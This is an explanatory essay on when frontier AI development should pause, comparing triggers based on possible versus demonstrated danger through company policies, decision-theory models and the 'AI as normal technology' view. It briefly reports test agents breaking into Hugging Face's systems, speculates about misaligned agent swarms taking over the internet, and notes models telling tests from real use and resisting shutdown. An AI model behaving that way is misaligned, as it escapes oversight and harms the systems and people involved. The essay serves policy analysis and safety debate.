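# When to pause AI development: possible danger or demonstrated danger as the trigger

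## What a pause trigger is and what kinds of evidence can set it off

A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance by an AI developer or a government, that obliges the developer to halt work on an AI system, restrict access to it or guard it more closely once the condition is met. Pause triggers apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because of concern about a few abilities, such as helping a layperson make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. Many people who share this concern agree that some finding should stop the work, but they disagree about which one. Some would stop as soon as nobody can show that a system is safe, others only once someone has shown that it is dangerous.

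The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), a well-known early call for a pause, did not include a trigger. The open letter asked all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it did not cite a test result. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

Companies took a different approach. In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, described in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a scheme under which a developer keeps building until tests find an ability it cannot yet handle safely. Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect that month, and OpenAI published its own in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or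 release a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published policies, eight of which contained conditions for halting development.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable two newly released models, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). OpenAI held back training runs and internal work that summer. In February, Anthropic had rolled back its earlier promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

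### Condition, response, resumption

A complete pause trigger has a condition, a response and a rule for resuming, and METR's 2023 scheme includes all three. It asked developers to name the observations that would indicate it "is (or strongly might be) unsafe" to continue. If those observations occur, developers pause further capability improvements until protective measures have caught up. Much of the later dispute is over whether a pause should require a finding that a model is unsafe, or only that it strongly might be, which takes much less evidence.

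The rule for resuming is easy to neglect. The 2023 letter set a minimum length of six months and a rather demanding standard for the safety protocols that experts were to write in that time: systems that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It didn't say what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months. By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the largest training run it held back in 2026 on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Outsiders can argue about whether those requirements were strict enough, which is hard to do when a pause ends on a fixed date.

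"Pause" can mean halting training, internal use or release, and each protects against different dangers. If a company halts release, the public cannot misuse the model, but it still runs inside the company, where a spy might steal it or the model itself might do damage. Halting training keeps new abilities from appearing but does nothing about those the model already has. As METR quotes it, OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

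A developer can also respond without halting development, for example by restricting access to a model. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced hacking-related functions of its Astra model only to a small group of testers at first. A developer can also strengthen safeguards by isolating the machines on which the model runs, monitoring what the model does, and encrypting its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for "pacing", which The Indian Express describes as leaving companies enough time for safeguards and outside checks without halting training. In most company policies, a pause is a fallback for when a model is ready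 before its safeguards are.

### What the condition measures

A condition for pausing has to be set on some quantity, and there are three candidates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) orders them by how close each is to the harm people fear.

A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. The great advantage of this measure is that the developer knows the figure before training starts. But compute predicts ability only loosely, and danger even more loosely, so Koessler and colleagues would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but never as the reason to stop one.

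A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy requires a response. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or a society will accept. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

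The risk a model adds can change while its abilities stay the same, and a capability threshold doesn't measure that change. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a certain weapon, each with a 1% chance of success, and a model raises that chance to 3%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, so the model adds 0.2. If police work halves the number of groups, the model adds only 0.1.

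Companies chose capability mostly because they can measure it. Risk is harder to estimate because there is little record of past AI accidents, the harms are rare and extreme, and no one group has all the relevant knowledge. The company knows its model, while intelligence agencies know who the attackers are and what they want. Koessler and colleagues found that, as a result, companies tended to ask whether a capability *could* lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from capability to harm, find the level of capability at which risk passes the limit, and make that level its trigger.

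A trigger can pause development of a system that is not dangerous (a false alarm) or let development continue on one that is (a missed danger). Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. No method of measurement can settle how strict the threshold should be. Koessler and colleagues class the right ratio of false alarms to missed dangers as a value judgment, and advocates of early and late triggers disagree most about that judgment.

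### An if-then commitment about weapons advice

A company trigger is usually an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The capability he calls a tripwire is the ability to coach a would-be attacker through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

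The developer must then adopt two safeguards. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice out of it, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear.

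Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is the hard part. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a pathogen that does not spread between people, but such studies are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service, see where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. A simpler method, and the most common in 2024, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

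These question sets are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that passes may or may not be a good one. Developers therefore build in a buffer and act when the tripwire seems near. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and set the alarm early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase before the tripwire. Such a buffer moves the trigger some way from proven danger toward possible danger, even in a policy worded entirely in terms of capabilities.

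Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six AI abilities as tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Each had to carry, roughly, a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after allowing for the defenses people would put up once they saw it coming. He suggests that AI-assisted fraud might fail this test, since banks would respond to the first cases by spending more on detection. For risks of that sort, waiting for the first harm seems reasonable.

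Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practicably run. A model that passes it might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check. He argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly. He concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a tripwire ability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough.

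### Three levels of evidence

There are three levels of knowledge about a model's danger. *Potential danger* means that nobody can make a good case either that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. *Confirmed capability* means that tests or expert judgment have established that the model can do something dangerous. *Confirmed harm* means that the model has caused real damage outside a test, or that someone has used it to do so.

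Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way a hypothetical model, Heron, could count as Critical is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

In March, the AI model Heron solves every problem in a standard set of hacking exercises. The exercises use flaws that other people had already found, so the perfect score does not show whether Heron can discover new flaws or only exploit known ones. It is evidence of potential danger. Whether work continues depends on who bears the burden of proof, that is, who loses if the evidence is missing. Work stops in March if Heron's developer must show that the model is safe, and continues if the people who want a pause must show that it is dangerous.

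In May, specialists test Heron on up-to-date browsers, operating systems and server software in a sealed laboratory. It finds flaws that nobody knew about and chains them into working break-ins, on enough systems to meet the definition. This confirms the capability, though nobody outside the laboratory has lost anything. OpenAI's Astra went from potential danger to confirmed capability in 25 days, between 7 August and 1 September 2026.

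Confirmed capability does not by itself make a system unsafe to use. Heron's developer may still be able to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Until May, the developer might have argued that Heron lacked the skill, but now it has to argue that refusals, monitoring and restricted access will prevent people from misusing it. Suppose the developer persuades its board and releases the model in June.

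In September a gang uses a stolen account to get past those safeguards and shuts down a hospital's network, which is confirmed harm. Withdrawing Heron still helps unless the gang has copied the weights, because then the developer can no longer switch off every copy.

If the specialists had tried hard in May and found that Heron could not discover new flaws, a halt in March would have been a false alarm that lost two months' work, and waiting would have done no harm.

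Real cases need not follow the levels in order, and evidence about one system can lead a developer to pause work on another. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after agents in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI states that Astra was not involved.

People who would wait before pausing tend to use the phrase "demonstrated danger", which can mean either confirmed capability or confirmed harm. Someone who means confirmed capability would have stopped Heron in May, before its release, based on a laboratory result. If the trigger were confirmed harm, the release would have gone ahead and the pause would have come in September, after the hospital's network went down.

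## The case for pausing when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer usually learns that a model might be dangerous some time before it learns whether the model is. People who favor an early trigger want the developer to stop during that interval. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems could do some kinds of harm that nobody can undo.
2. The first confirmed harm may be of that kind.
3. Developers need time to test a system and to build safeguards for it.
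4. A developer can lift a pause.

If all four are true, waiting for confirmed harm may mean waiting for a disaster, and waiting for confirmed capability may leave a developer with a dangerous model and no safeguards ready. By contrast, a developer that pauses too early loses some time and then resumes work.

The claim that some harms are irreversible is the easiest to defend. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and an engineered virus would keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model that helped someone design it. But the argument is much weaker for the many AI harms that can be repaired, such as fraud, which Karnofsky expected banks to spend more on detecting.

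The claim about the first harm is weaker. In the Hugging Face incident, a fairly small harm did come first. Amodei (2026) grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he still took the incident as a warning. He argues that a swarm of agents that was equally misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend) but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a small first harm is useful only when developers have time to respond before a large one becomes possible.

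These premises support two independent arguments. The argument from *unequal errors* is that a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so a developer should pause on fairly weak evidence, even if it could build safeguards overnight. The argument from *lead time* is that preparation has to start before the danger arrives, even if everyone knew exactly which models were going to be dangerous, and when. Amodei's case for pacing is largely a lead-time argument, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

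### Unequal errors

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. Write F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a missed danger. If the developer pauses, it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of pausing is (1 − p)F. If it continues, it makes a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of continuing is pM. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

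(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should pause when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a 1/11 chance of danger, or about 9%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%. So a developer that is 95% sure its model is safe should continue if a missed danger is 10 times as bad and pause if it is 100 times as bad.

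The formula also gives a usable meaning to "cannot rule out danger", which is literally true of every model. For practical purposes, a developer has ruled out danger once the evidence brings its probability below F/(F + M).

An invented example shows what happens when the developer has an imperfect test. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 20% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 18 dangerous models and 196 safe ones, 214 in all, and a flagged model is dangerous with probability 18/214, or 8.4%. A regulator could choose among three policies:

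| Policy | Safe models paused | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if M = 100F | Total cost if M = 10F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 20 | 2,000F | 200F |
| Pause when the test flags a model | 196 | 2 | 396F | 216F |
| Always pause | 980 | 0 | 980F | 980F |

When M is 100F, pausing on a flag leads to by far the smallest total loss, even though 196 of the 214 pauses are false alarms. The large share of unnecessary pauses therefore doesn't show that the trigger was a bad one, because a good trigger will mostly stop safe models if disasters are rare and very harmful.

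When M is 10F, never pausing does slightly better, with a total loss of 200F compared with 216F for pausing on every flag. The test is as accurate as before and still catches nine dangerous models out of ten. But a flagged model's 8.4% chance of being dangerous is now below the 9.1% at which pausing becomes worthwhile, so someone can decline to pause on a flag without being careless or misunderstanding the evidence.

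Pausing when the test flags a model becomes better than never pausing once M is about 11 times F. Always pausing becomes the best policy only when M is more than 392 times F, because missing two dangerous models then outweighs 784 extra false alarms. This is awkward for anyone who wants to pause whenever there is any doubt, because that amounts to always pausing. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to wait for proof in every case. People who agree on every fact about the models and the test can still defend three different policies if they assign different values to M/F.

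A better test would settle some of these disputes. If it flagged only 5% of safe models, a flagged model would have a 27% chance of being dangerous. Even with M at 10F, pausing whenever a model is flagged would then result in a loss of 69F, compared with 200F for never pausing.

All these figures assume that a pause removes the danger. If it removes only a fraction r of the expected loss, the threshold becomes F/(F + rM). With M at 100F and r at one tenth, the threshold rises back to 9.1%, and the developer should not pause on a flag. A pause might achieve that little if a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model, or if the developer halted only the release when the danger was theft.

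The formula also covers only two choices, but a developer can often pause the risky part of its work and continue the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Suppose a partial pause has a tenth of the downside of a full one and removes 90% of the danger. Even with M at 10F, the partial pause is then justified at any probability of danger above 1.1%. Someone who would reject a full pause at a probability of 8.4% might well accept a partial one.

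Somebody also has to estimate F and M, and both must be finite. If M is infinite, as some people consider the loss from human extinction to be, the threshold is zero, and a developer could never build anything with any chance of ending in disaster. Strict versions of the precautionary principle have the same defect. The argument is strongest when the loss is large but finite and some evidence supports the probability estimate.

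### Lead time

Suppose a developer needs four weeks to test for a dangerous ability and eight more to build safeguards against it, and its next model will gain that ability on 1 June. To have the safeguards ready by then, it must start testing by 9 March. If it starts testing on 1 June instead, it gets the result on 29 June and finishes the safeguards on 24 August. For the first four weeks it is running a dangerous model without knowing it, and for the next eight it must either pause or accept the risk. The trigger therefore has to fire before the danger arrives, early enough to leave time for both testing and building safeguards.

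OpenAI's record gives some idea of lead times. When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, it had not yet specified safeguards for models at the Critical level. If a model reached that level before the company had specified safeguards, it was to halt further development until it had done so. It had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

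The first High model in cybersecurity came only about six months before a possibly Critical one. Nearly sixteen months after the framework came out, OpenAI was still building the protections that a Critical model would need. On 18 August, the company reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. It also still planned to revise the framework.

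If OpenAI had waited for confirmation on 1 September before tightening controls on Astra, the model would have run inside the company under weaker controls for another 25 days. The large training run restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the warning of 7 August. If the security work had started on 1 September and also taken three weeks, the run would have restarted around 22 September. Three weeks is probably an underestimate, because OpenAI had already begun to harden its systems after the Hugging Face incident.

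Training a model to refuse misuse is also slow. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, that sought forbidden help with hacking. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. The company credits the improvement to new training techniques, which a developer can't put in place immediately when a danger is discovered.

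But lead time is mainly a reason to prepare early, and a developer that prepares early enough may not have to pause. Under the framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally decided that it has. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies protections before a model reaches the thresholds in its policy. A pause becomes necessary when a model gains the ability before the protections are ready, as happened with parts of the work on Astra.

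Some triggers are bound to be met late. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes what the company calls a lagging indicator. A model meets it if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in about four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. If that took three months, the company would be roughly three generations further on before the trigger was met. The framework also has an alternative that could be met sooner, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but somebody would have to recognize that a model had reached that level.

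The margin also has to grow as progress speeds up. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that METR published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double speed, a margin of ability that used to give six months' warning would give only three. Engineers may still need as long as before to build the safeguards. AI might speed up that work too, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

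Anthropic has tried to gain lead time by slowing development. Global News reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next ones, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it later. The owner can develop the land next year, but can't turn a developed site back into wilderness. Arrow and Fisher found that, even if the owner doesn't particularly dislike risk, the expected benefits of developing now must exceed the costs by some margin to make up for the lost chance to act on better information. Claude Henry similarly found, in *Investment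 Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The extra value of waiting, called option value, can be large. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and nobody can undo the release. Releasing it today is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 on average, compared with 0 for never releasing it.

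Now suppose that three months of study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 8. The developer would release the model only if it proved safe, so waiting is worth 0.92 × 8 = 7.36, about six times as much as releasing today. The error-cost formula leads to the same conclusion if F is the loss from a three-month delay rather than from giving up the model for good. With F at 2 and M at 100, the developer should wait whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%.

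The whole gain comes from what the developer learns. If it learned nothing in the three months, it would face the same choice as before with less to gain. Supporters of an early trigger therefore have to explain what they expect to learn or build during a pause. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Global News reports that the time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

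When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to spend or how fast to grow, the prospect of better information can justify either more caution now or less. Larry Epstein showed this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980).

The prospect of learning more can justify less precaution now, because knowledge makes later precautions more effective. For example, a developer with a fixed budget for safeguards might not know whether the main danger from its next model will be in biology or hacking. If it will never find out, it has to spread the money over both dangers now, but if it will find out next month, before anyone can use the model, it may do best to save most of the money until then.

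Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich worked out when each effect wins in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000). In their model, people consume something today that may later turn out to have done damage. For a widely used family of utility functions, which describe how much people value each level of consumption, the prospect of learning calls for more caution today only if "prudence" is more than twice "risk aversion". Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertainty, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save for the future. (For a utility function u, risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″.)

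In the standard case where people's attitude to a gamble depends only on the share of their wealth at stake, the condition holds when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below one. Economists commonly assume a value of one or more. In this model, the prospect of learning has no effect on how cautious to be now if the coefficient is exactly one, and is a reason for *less* caution now if it is above one.

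The example of the model release still holds despite this result, because it was a choice between releasing and not releasing. Publishing a model's weights is about as close as AI comes to clearing a forest, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies well. Whether to train the next model on 20% or 40% more computing power is a matter of degree, and an advocate of caution can't settle it just by pointing out that everyone will know more next year.

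AI also differs from wild land because researchers can learn some things about it only by building more capable systems and watching how they behave. A pause might delay that knowledge too, whereas Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built on the land.

### The 2023 argument for a conditional pause

In 2023 some people who took the risk of catastrophe seriously argued on these grounds for a conditional pause rather than an immediate one. Regulators would require a developer to stop improving its systems once standardized tests showed that a system had reached a set level of risk, with some room for error. One suggested test was whether a model could copy itself and keep running on its own. The developer might have to stop when the model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The developer could resume only after showing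 that the associated risks would not arise.

Supporters gave several reasons for preferring a conditional pause to a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came, and developers would have learned from real use how people misuse models. Clearer evidence of danger would also increase the political will to pause, so a later pause might last longer and give researchers more time in total. A conditional pause would also be easier to agree on, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Most people can also accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

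They also conceded that a condition is harder to explain to the public than a ban, gives companies more opportunities to game it, and might not trigger a pause in time. They proposed setting it low enough to make this last risk tiny, for example by requiring a pause as soon as a model passed ten of the autonomy tests then in use. Like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, a condition set that low moves the trigger toward possible danger.

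The supporters gave some weight to two objections. Developers may advance suddenly when a pause ends, because computing power and ideas have built up in the meantime, and less careful competitors may use the pause to catch up. The supporters thought both outcomes were less bad than continuing with a model that might well be very dangerous. Advocates of an immediate pause raised a different objection, applying the lead-time argument to governments. They argued that international agreements take years to negotiate, so a government that starts negotiating only once the condition is met has waited too long.

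Amodei gave a similar reason in September 2026 for having seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when he saw little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study the dangers of such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. The case for using it is also more urgent, since he expects much less warning.

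### Which dangers count

There is no end to the dangers that nobody can rule out, so an early trigger needs some limit on which of them count. OpenAI drew up one in April 2025. It tracks a capability, and sets thresholds for it, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which the company lists in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and defines in the framework itself:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
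- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level that OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools that existed in about 2021.
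- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm as soon as it occurred, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

In 2025 three areas met all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The last criterion resembles the premises about irreversible harm and the first disaster. If a harm arrives all at once or has no remedy, nobody can wait for the first case and then respond. OpenAI accepts this, noting that net-new risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". It also treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Both positions favor acting before anyone has confirmed a danger.

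The requirement that a risk be measurable has the opposite effect, because dangers that nobody knows how to test for get no threshold, even though they are among the hardest to rule out. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate group of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It put a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown in the same group because it considered its account of how this would cause harm too immature. OpenAI studies these risks and may track them later, but until then they have no High or Critical level at which it must stop.

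OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether in 2025. In the first version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. The company decided that the risk did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems called for a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk. The criteria do seem badly suited to harms that build up slowly. If AI systems gradually changed what millions of people believed, the damage might never be sudden, and by the time it was plainly severe it might be very hard to reverse.

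In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested thresholds based on general ability rather than a list of dangers. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive level. The levels would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before passing the first level, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. A rule like this could catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for. It would also stop some models that had become better at predicting text without becoming more dangerous.

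## The case for waiting until danger is confirmed

People who want evidence of danger before anyone acts would reject a rule that stops a model merely for getting better at predicting text. Some of them doubt that stopping a model is the right response even when there is evidence of danger. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. If AI is like that, they argue, drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence will make things worse.

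Most people who hold this view write about regulation in general and say little about pauses. Their arguments still apply to pauses, because a compulsory pause is one of the heaviest burdens a government could place on a developer.

### Confirmation of what?

Some people want harm to be confirmed before AI development is restricted. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. They objected in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major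 catastrophe" (quoted in Transformer, an AI policy publication).

Others ask for evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), written by 17 researchers including Narayanan, comes closer to treating confirmed capability as the trigger. It asks for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also proposes a blueprint that would match conditions to policy responses in advance. The example conditions include "specific model capabilities" as well as "specific demonstrated harms", so a laboratory result could be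 enough to trigger a response.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened. Even when it is warranted, they would usually rather strengthen society's defenses than restrict the model.

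These standards would lead to different decisions about Heron, the hypothetical hacking model. A blueprint like the one Bommasani and colleagues propose could require a response to the laboratory result in May. Casado would first want to know whether Heron found flaws that existing tools miss. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably have spent the spring and summer helping hospitals secure their networks.

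The arguments for waiting are much stronger for small, repeated harms such as online fraud than for sudden, irreversible ones such as an engineered pandemic.

### Forecasting harm from test scores

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can infer much about the real world from a test score. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practice law. The exam rewards remembered knowledge, while a lawyer's hardest work often has no single right answer. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work.

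They make a similar complaint about estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can price a car policy using thousands of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction".

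This is a difficulty for the error-cost formula, which needs a probability. How much it matters depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose that experts' estimates of a danger run from 0.1% to 10%. If a missed danger is 5 times as bad, pausing makes sense only when the probability is above about 17%, so none of the experts should want a pause. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.01%, and all of them should. The choice depends on whose estimate is right only when the ratio is in between, for instance at 100 times as bad, where the threshold is about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that estimates of how bad each error would be are guesses too, and that nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would reduce the risk or increase it.

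But unreliable tests can also make a system look safer or better than it is. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a sepsis detection tool made by Epic, a health software company. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

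Unreliable forecasts are a good reason to wait when the danger is fraud, because a count of actual losses will soon replace them. But there may be no count for a pandemic until it is too late, so a developer that waits also relies on an unreliable forecast that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime.

### From capability to harm

A model's dangerous capabilities lead to harm through misuse only if someone wants to do damage, gets the model's help and overcomes any defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a terrorist with good advice about pathogens would still need materials, specialized equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can make each of these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the same measures work against terrorists who don't use AI.

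They also think a model is a poor place to stop misuse, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A criminal and a marketer might both ask for the same persuasive email to one employee of a company. The criminal's plan to steal a password would appear only in the other software he uses. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would be useless to the marketer. Email filters and secure browsers stop more attacks and interfere less with legitimate work.

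Tests of hacking ability often leave out the defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and confirmed that it was a real advance in autonomous hacking. But the test had no security teams fighting back, no real-time monitoring and no penalty for setting off an alarm, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm concludes that nobody can assume the model would succeed against a well-defended organization, though poorly secured ones are increasingly exposed.

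Confirmed capability is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, but the other conditions for harm can change quickly. Suppose 100 people a year want to carry out a certain attack, 20 of them get a model's help, and 5% of those 20 overcome the defenses. That makes one successful attack a year. If another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model and all 100 get help, successful attacks rise to five a year, although no model has become more capable. Defenders would have to cut the success rate from 5% to 1% to return to one attack a year.

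Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of spread. They estimate that widely available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, and conclude that restrictions gain too little time to be the main defense. But a few months may be what someone making the lead-time argument wants. Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. The two sides are closer on this than they seem, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that agreements to test models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time.

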